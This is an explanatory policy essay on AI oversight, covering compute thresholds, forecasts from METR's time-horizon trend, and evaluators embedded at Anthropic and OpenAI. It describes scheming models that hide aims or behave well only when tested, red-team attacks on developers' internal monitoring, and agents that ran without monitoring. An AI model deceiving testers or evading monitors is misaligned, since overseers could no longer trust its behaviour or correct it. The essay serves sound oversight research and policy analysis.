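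Reinforcement learning is also harder to spot from outside than pretraining. Pretraining needs thousands of chips in constant communication, so developers usually put them close together. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model can write attempted solutions in many separate data centres, and this work may look just like serving customers in a utility's records. No measure of training compute captures the gains that models such as o1 make by reasoning for longer.

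OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use pretraining loss as one basis for shared limits on their progress. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research but warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. A legal threshold that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive.

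Some researchers would rather regulate what companies use their chips for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses a law should count as making AI more capable. They want a definition that is hard to evade by relabeling work, and they would rather count some harmless research than miss work that speeds up progress. To apply it, officials would have to see which jobs ran on which chips, which satellite images and power bills don't show. Someone would also have to judge whether a project described as safety research really was.

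### Knowing whom to watch

Defenders of compute monitoring can accept most of this and still want the data. They can argue that it helps officials decide which companies to watch, while people who test models or work inside those companies can find out what they have built. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even after describing how little of it went into most Claude models. A company with 100,000 chips can try many more ideas than one with 1,000 and run far more AI agents to help.

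This defence is convincing for the leading developers, but it supports counting a company's total computing power rather than the operations used for each model, because a developer can keep every model below a threshold without reducing the number of chips it has. The total would also be easier to check against the company's chip purchases and electricity use. This approach is similar to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to select companies by their spending, and a law could use both.

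The defence is weaker for smaller or hidden developers. Plan A, a proposal for an international pause, assumed that countries could safely publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Another commenter concludes only that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that even with this year's improvements, a developer would need about 10^26 operations to match Anthropic's Fable 5.0. If he is right, a covert project would still need a very large cluster, at least for now.

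Monitoring the leading developers could still give a government some warning about smaller ones. At sixfold gains a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's leading model in about 15 months, and one with a hundredth could do so in about two and a half years. Officials who found a dangerous capability at a large developer would have roughly that long to prepare before much smaller developers had it too, unless the model was copied. Theft of its weights would eliminate the delay, and training on its answers could shorten it considerably.

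## Whether capability trends can be forecast well enough to act on

Officials who find a dangerous capability at a large developer may have a year or two to prepare before smaller developers match it. A good forecast would let them start before even the large developer had the capability. But "forecast" can refer to three different tasks. The first is extending a trend that researchers have already measured, such as the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. The second is predicting when a particular dangerous ability will appear, such as finding flaws in encryption. The third is predicting harm in the world, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Forecasters have done fairly well at extending trends and much worse at predicting when abilities will appear, and they have almost no record of predicting harm.

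### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which has roughly this form:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

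An official cannot tell from a model's time horizon which tasks the model can do. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

The figure also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success but only 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent. A curve through those two points gives a rough guess of about four minutes at 99 percent. METR does not publish 99 percent figures because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. The four-minute horizon would matter to a hospital that wanted to rely on a model, while the 16-hour horizon would matter to a hacker who can try a hundred times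 and needs one success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR acknowledges limits to these numbers. Its main task set consists mostly of self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score. The people it times have about as much context as a new contractor, so someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. Agents do worse on messier work. The older task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long, and METR's 95 percent interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. An evaluation also takes at least one or two weeks,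 and METR does not evaluate every release.

### How earlier extrapolations did

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about six hours by November 2026. It actually reached 27 hours, four and a half times as long, although METR measured it on different tasks. A doubling every four months would have given almost exactly 27 hours. Kwa and colleagues had noticed a possible speed-up in 2024, so a reader could have made the better forecast at the time, but only by giving more weight to a handful of recent models than to six years of data.

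Estimates of the pace of capability growth have kept changing. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) found that its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it changed its set of tasks.

An error in the doubling time affects a forecast more than an error in the current time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Suppose an official wants to forecast when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from 27 hours,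 that takes 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months at the current pace, which gives a date of September 2027. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times longer or shorter, the date moves about four months earlier or later. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the date moves to the middle of 2028.

Part of the past trend may also reflect how METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025. This is a reason to distrust growth rates from those years, but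 it cannot explain the fast growth since, because the best models' horizons are now far above 30 minutes.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was then just over two hours. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the group's members, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later revised this figure to about 75 percent.

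Forecasts made in early 2026 underestimated the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published predictions for the year on 14 January. About a month later, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative". A much larger panel did little better. In April, the experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest time horizon at 80 percent success by the end of the year. Mythos Preview came within 20 minutes of that on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The same experts expected a model to reach eight hours at 80 percent success by 2030, but the recent trend would reach that level around the end of 2026 without any acceleration.

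### From a trend to a named ability

Even with a perfect forecast of the time horizon, officials would not know when models will be able to do a particular dangerous thing. When AI companies told the NSA about their work on encryption, they said their own progress had been unexpectedly fast, even though they had more data on their models than any outside forecaster.

Some public tests have produced similar surprises. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), experts had put the chance of this at 8.6 percent, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had put it at 2.3 percent. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By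 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A regulator who had planned two years of testing around the March score would have had to start again within eight months.

The time horizon may be of limited use for predicting when AI will automate AI research. METR's tasks resemble parts of that work, but research also requires judgement about what is worth trying, and the measured gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November report included some tests of judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on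 Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The AI Futures Project used to rely on time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers with AI work 1.5 times as fast as before, the gain is 0.5, and the forecaster estimates how long it takes to double. One doubling would make engineers twice as fast as they were without AI, and the next would make them three times as fast. This is closer to what officials want to know,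 but it relies partly on employees' estimates of their own speed, and somebody still has to decide what speed-up would count as full automation.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the extrapolations with real work inside companies. At 80 percent success, horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported in November that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, whereas METR's horizon was 27 hours. The two figures are hard to compare directly because the tasks differ and staff choose which ones to hand over. But OpenAI's rate was 23 percent in March, so agents are also improving quickly at real work. I think Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat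 METR's horizon as a measure of what agents can do in an office, and a weaker reason to expect progress to slow.

### From an ability to harm

A model may have a dangerous ability that its users cannot turn into harm. By 2025 the leading models outscored experts on several written biology tests, and many people worried that the models could help a beginner make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

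The researchers gave all participants internet access and gave a randomly chosen half access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without coaching in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. The researchers mainly measured how many participants finished the three core tasks.

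Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish. Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent) did. The forecasters overestimated both how easily beginners could do the work and how much AI would help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

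The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of those without it. They also tended to get further through each procedure. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical one about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier.

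A real attacker would face further obstacles, such as obtaining materials and equipment and combining the steps into one project. An attacker with some training might also get more out of a model than these beginners did. Benchmarks don't measure these factors or how many people want to cause an epidemic, so a forecaster would need to estimate them separately to predict harm.

### Two forecasts that an official cannot average

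An official who reads only the headlines will see that one group of experts expects transformative AI in about 2050 and another expects it in 2027. No forecaster has predicted that anything in particular will happen in 2038 or 2039, so averaging the two dates would not produce a meaningful forecast.

| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | April and May 2026 | November 2026 |
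| Milestone | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Condition | A majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
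| Forecast | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters | Likely in 2027 |

Both forecasts could be right, because a company could automate its own research years before it sold an affordable system that outperformed good lawyers, accountants and architects.

The panel's date is also easy to misread because it assumes that the milestone will come before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance and named 2050 as the median year if it happened. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. They also imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, the year by which the experts gave a 25 percent chance under the same assumption.

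Different definitions explain at most part of the gap. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard of ability than the panel's, though the panel also required a commercial product at a limited price. An official can learn more by finding out why the groups differ than by averaging their forecasts. The AI Futures Project relied most on METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, which the panel could not have seen in May. The official could send both groups that assessment and ask each for the probability of the same carefully defined event by the end of 2028.

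METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if models achieved certain results. METR described significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply. Some people expect automated research to transform the economy, and others are sceptical.

The new AI Futures forecast is less certain than the group's agreement on 2027 suggests. Its different methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and several of them use the same evidence from Anthropic, so they do not independently confirm one another. Before METR's assessment, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as that assessment implied. To its credit, the group has changed its forecasts quickly and openly, but a regulator who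 had built a two-year plan around the August forecast would have had to replace the plan in November.

### Acting on an alarm that is usually false

Officials can act on a warning without an exact date, but they need to know how often such warnings are right. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes a dangerous jump in capability in 2 percent of quarters. Suppose also that officials have an indicator that raises an alarm in 90 percent of those quarters and a false alarm in 10 percent of the other quarters.

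In 1,000 quarters there would be 20 with jumps and 980 without. The indicator would raise 18 real alarms and 98 false ones, so only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 15 percent, would be real. The earlier rule for updating odds gives the same answer, with a likelihood ratio of 9. The absence of an alarm would be much more informative, since it would lower the chance of a jump to about 0.2 percent.

At 15 percent, officials should weigh the cost of each response against the harm it would prevent if the alarm were real. Suppose a capability jump nobody prepared for would do $5 billion of harm.

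| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the alarm is real | Expected benefit at 15.5 percent | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand full test results and repeat the most worrying tests | $1 million | $250 million | $39 million | Yes |
| Send evaluators into the company for a month | $5 million | $500 million | $78 million | Yes |
| Delay release by 30 days | $300 million | $2 billion | $310 million | Barely |
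| Halt training for six months | $5 billion | $4 billion | $620 million | No |

Officials could therefore investigate every alarm, but they would want more evidence before delaying a release. A second, independent indicator of the same quality would raise the chance of a real jump to about 62 percent. That would clearly justify the delay, but still not the halt.

The answer changes if the stakes are larger. If the jump would do $500 billion of harm and a halt would still prevent four-fifths of it, halting would be worth its $5 billion cost even without an indicator, because a 2 percent chance of preventing $400 billion of harm is worth $8 billion. An alarm would raise the expected benefit to about $62 billion, and a quiet indicator would lower it to about $0.9 billion, so officials with the indicator would halt training after an alarm and let it continue in quiet quarters. The main argument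 would then be about whether the harm could be that large, which is roughly where some of the public debate about pausing AI already stands.

Nobody could check the indicator's accuracy quickly, either. At these rates, it would raise an alarm about once every two years and a correct one about once every 14 years. Officials would have to rely on estimates of its accuracy long before it had a track record.

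### How much warning forecasts have given

Extending METR's trend has given more than a year of warning about the general direction of capabilities, but the predicted dates could also be off by more than a year. An official who relied on the seven-month doubling time in March 2025 would have expected a 16-hour time horizon in about September 2027. METR measured one in May 2026, 16 months earlier.

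A rough forecast is still useful for decisions that do not depend on an exact date. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the current pace, the time horizon would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would be about six times as long by the time the evaluators started. Legislators can conclude that 18 months is a long delay without knowing which of these trends will hold.

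Forecasts of specific abilities have given much less notice. Forecasters thought a gold-medal score at the Olympiad very unlikely, and officials learned of the encryption findings from the companies, not from a forecast. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for automated AI research is right, it leaves at most 14 months. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for automated coding, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

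Officials have had late measurements of harm and no reliable advance warning of it. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released better models. A government could shorten that delay by continuously funding similar trials and testing models before their release, but developers would have to provide those models.

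## Whether outsiders can see how developers behave

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in November, mainly because of one assessment by METR. Public benchmarks would not have been enough for that assessment, which METR could write only because Anthropic had let METR's staff study the company's internal data.

Much of what an overseer would like to know about a developer can't be seen in its products. A company may have a model well ahead of anything it sells, and may be using that model to build the next one. Its managers may see a warning sign during training and carry on, or let a safeguard lapse. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 disclosed several such cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights two internal models and an episode in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A blog post, *Anthropic's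 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company also found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content.

Outsiders could not have found that gap, and Anthropic's staff missed it for most of a year. Even an honest developer can report only what its employees have noticed.

### What each channel can show

| Channel | What it can show | What it can miss |
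|---|---|---|
| Published risk reports | What the company has concluded and promised | Evidence the company leaves out; problems it has not noticed |
| Tests before release | What a finished model can do, and how it behaves in tests | Models the company keeps for itself; how staff trained the model and handled warnings |
| Disclosure required by law | Comparable facts from every company, with penalties for lying | Anything outside the legal definitions |
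| Employees who speak out | Ignored warnings and pressure from managers | Problems nobody dares to report; often the documents that would prove a claim |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal data, unreleased models and how staff work | Whatever the company declines to show them |

Published reports are more useful when somebody can check them. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report's evidence supported this conclusion. It considered a survey of how staff used the model too small and too crude. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, an error that someone who had read only Anthropic's summary could hardly have spotted. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had come out since, including its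 own tests.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that examining only the final version of a model before release will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides aims its developer did not intend. If an early version lies to its testers and the developer trains it further until the lying stops, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to behave well only in tests. An evaluator who sees only the final version has little evidence to tell which. Apollo wants outsiders to also study the intermediate versions, what the training rewarded, and how staff responded to warning signs. This could reveal that managers had ignored a warning, which no test of the finished model can show.

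A law can add a penalty for lying. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But legislators have to decide in advance what companies must disclose, and the Hugging Face breach showed that a serious event can easily fall outside their definitions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

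An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of what such an evaluator can find out.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

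Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the access Anthropic gave METR exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and on what employees said.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

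Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

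Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that recent unreleased models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that it had. He adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Well-informed people outside the company had therefore been wrong about something its internal data could show them.

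The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the main reason for the speed-up. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. An official who received only the poll results would have seen signs of a far larger change than METR found.

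METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October.

### A report that said "not yet"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which readers of the public version would have wanted to see.

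According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's "less than two" was not false, and the good-faith exception in SB 53 would probably protect it. A law against lying does little when a company publishes a defensible figure without disclosing how close it is to the threshold.

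Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have prompted the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

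By then the July models were almost four months old. METR's time horizon currently doubles in slightly less time than that, so a regulator that needed this information to decide whether to require a safeguard would have received it about one doubling late.

### The evidence that METR could not publish

Readers cannot check most of METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

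Mowshowitz writes that the missing material includes analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss because bottlenecks will largely determine whether the acceleration continues. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop it over the next year. Other researchers cannot check this finding themselves, and METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

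Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the redacted passages describe methods that speed up research, publishing them might help every competitor move faster, which would worsen the problem METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Cotra (2026) had described the harm of such secrecy six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could mark true or false. In accounting, an auditor's signature is credible because other accountants know what the auditor had to check. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules yet, and such rules are hard to develop when only a few people can see the evidence. The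 assessment supports her argument, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second team is most likely to disagree about evidence of that kind.

Officials or a rival evaluator could read the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would at least give the evidence to people outside the arrangement, although members of Congress would need technical staff to understand it.

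### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in mid-October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

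OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in mid-November and described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Many evaluators had already set out what they thought such agreements should contain. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared in September. Its more than 100 signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and a former chief AI officer of the NSA.

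| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | The Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for assessing risk | An agreed scope for each assessor | Models, serious incidents, and training, deployment and safety practices |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish; OpenAI can request delays | Evaluators keep full editorial control and release findings and evidence |
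| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information | A time-limited process, only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety |

An advantage of OpenAI's approach is that several specialists may notice different things, and readers can learn from their disagreements. But a problem that falls between two agreed scopes may be nobody's responsibility. A delay could also be harmful when a finding concerns a model that staff are already using.

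The word "narrow" in Anthropic's terms deserves some caution, because the company had the right to redact anything non-public from the November assessment. METR's next few reports will show whether Anthropic now removes less. The Forum's letter might not have prevented the November redactions either, since a company can describe almost any research method as intellectual property.

The letter also calls for companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, and to give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable work. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably not meet this condition because it also helps its clients adopt Claude. Some signatories run organisations that could win evaluation work, though strict independence conditions would also cost them business.

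Under its own rules, Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, refuses work that would misrepresent its research, and shares sensitive information with as few people as it can. The rule about financial interests is easy to enforce, but it does not cover friendships or the hope of a future job.

### Seven design questions

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses the choices that developers and evaluators have to make before an assessment starts: its scope, how evaluators gather information, how long they stay, when the work happens, the terms of engagement, what the public learns, and whom evaluators alert if they find something dangerous.

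GovAI recommends that developers begin now with assessments of at least three areas: how they monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Monitoring seems a sensible place to begin, given METR's record. In March one of METR's employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

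Escalation is probably the hardest of the seven questions to settle by contract. If an evaluator learns that managers are about to give a model wide permissions over the company's servers despite their safety team's objections, a quarterly report would come too late. The Forum's letter would let evaluators speak promptly and without filtering to the company's board, which helps if the board does not know about the plan. If the board has already approved it, the evaluator can still publish a warning, but the company can first remove whatever the redaction terms allow.

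### Employees who speak out

Two resignations drew far more public attention than most technical reports. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes the surge of concern that followed. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

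Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because he oversaw the kind of reports that outsiders rely on. But an investigator can do little with the word "broken". A statement that managers skipped a named test on a certain date would be easier to check and harder for the company to answer in general terms. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may hesitate to give that much detail, even when the law would protect them.

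Resignation also removes a witness from the company. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who care about safety to leave the frontier developers. If many did, the companies might lose staff they need and slow down, but fewer of the people who remained would be inclined to report that their company had ignored a warning.

American law protects only some employees who report concerns. SB 53 covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Robinson's role would probably have qualified for SB 53's protection. A product engineer who discovered a disabled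 safeguard might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which applies when an employee reasonably suspects that the employer has broken the law.

That limit is serious because much of the worrying conduct is legal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes an open letter from current and former AI employees, who complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity". CSET wants staff who see a company breaking its own commitments to have a secure line to a government body, and perhaps payments to offset the damage to their careers.

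Other laws protect whistleblowers in particular cases. Since Anthropic went public in November, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected employees who report suspected fraud against its shareholders, which could include a misleading statement about risk in a securities filing. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August. Anthropic also has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its own safety policy. Reporting a mistake internally can get it fixed quickly, but it is much less useful if the people who receive the report made the decision in question.

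### Private evaluators and officials

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The critic SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this comparison is badly misleading because METR is too close to the company, too small and too easy to remove.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a centre that also hosts some of them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), notes that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has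 always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

METR refuses cash from the developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also points to a $10 million grant from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. He suspects the donors expected the money to reach METR but concedes he can't prove it. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing a grant of that size would hurt METR but probably not force it to close.

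METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its social circle is, and so far that conduct counts in its favour. It said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, and it questioned how the August report had described the speed-up. A captured evaluator could easily have avoided making either criticism. However, neither forced Anthropic to delay a product, and METR's independence has not yet been tested with billions of dollars at stake.

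The small size of outside evaluators is harder to fix. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. A team of six inside the company is also far smaller than the Federal Reserve's team at each of the largest banks. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets also needs good security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

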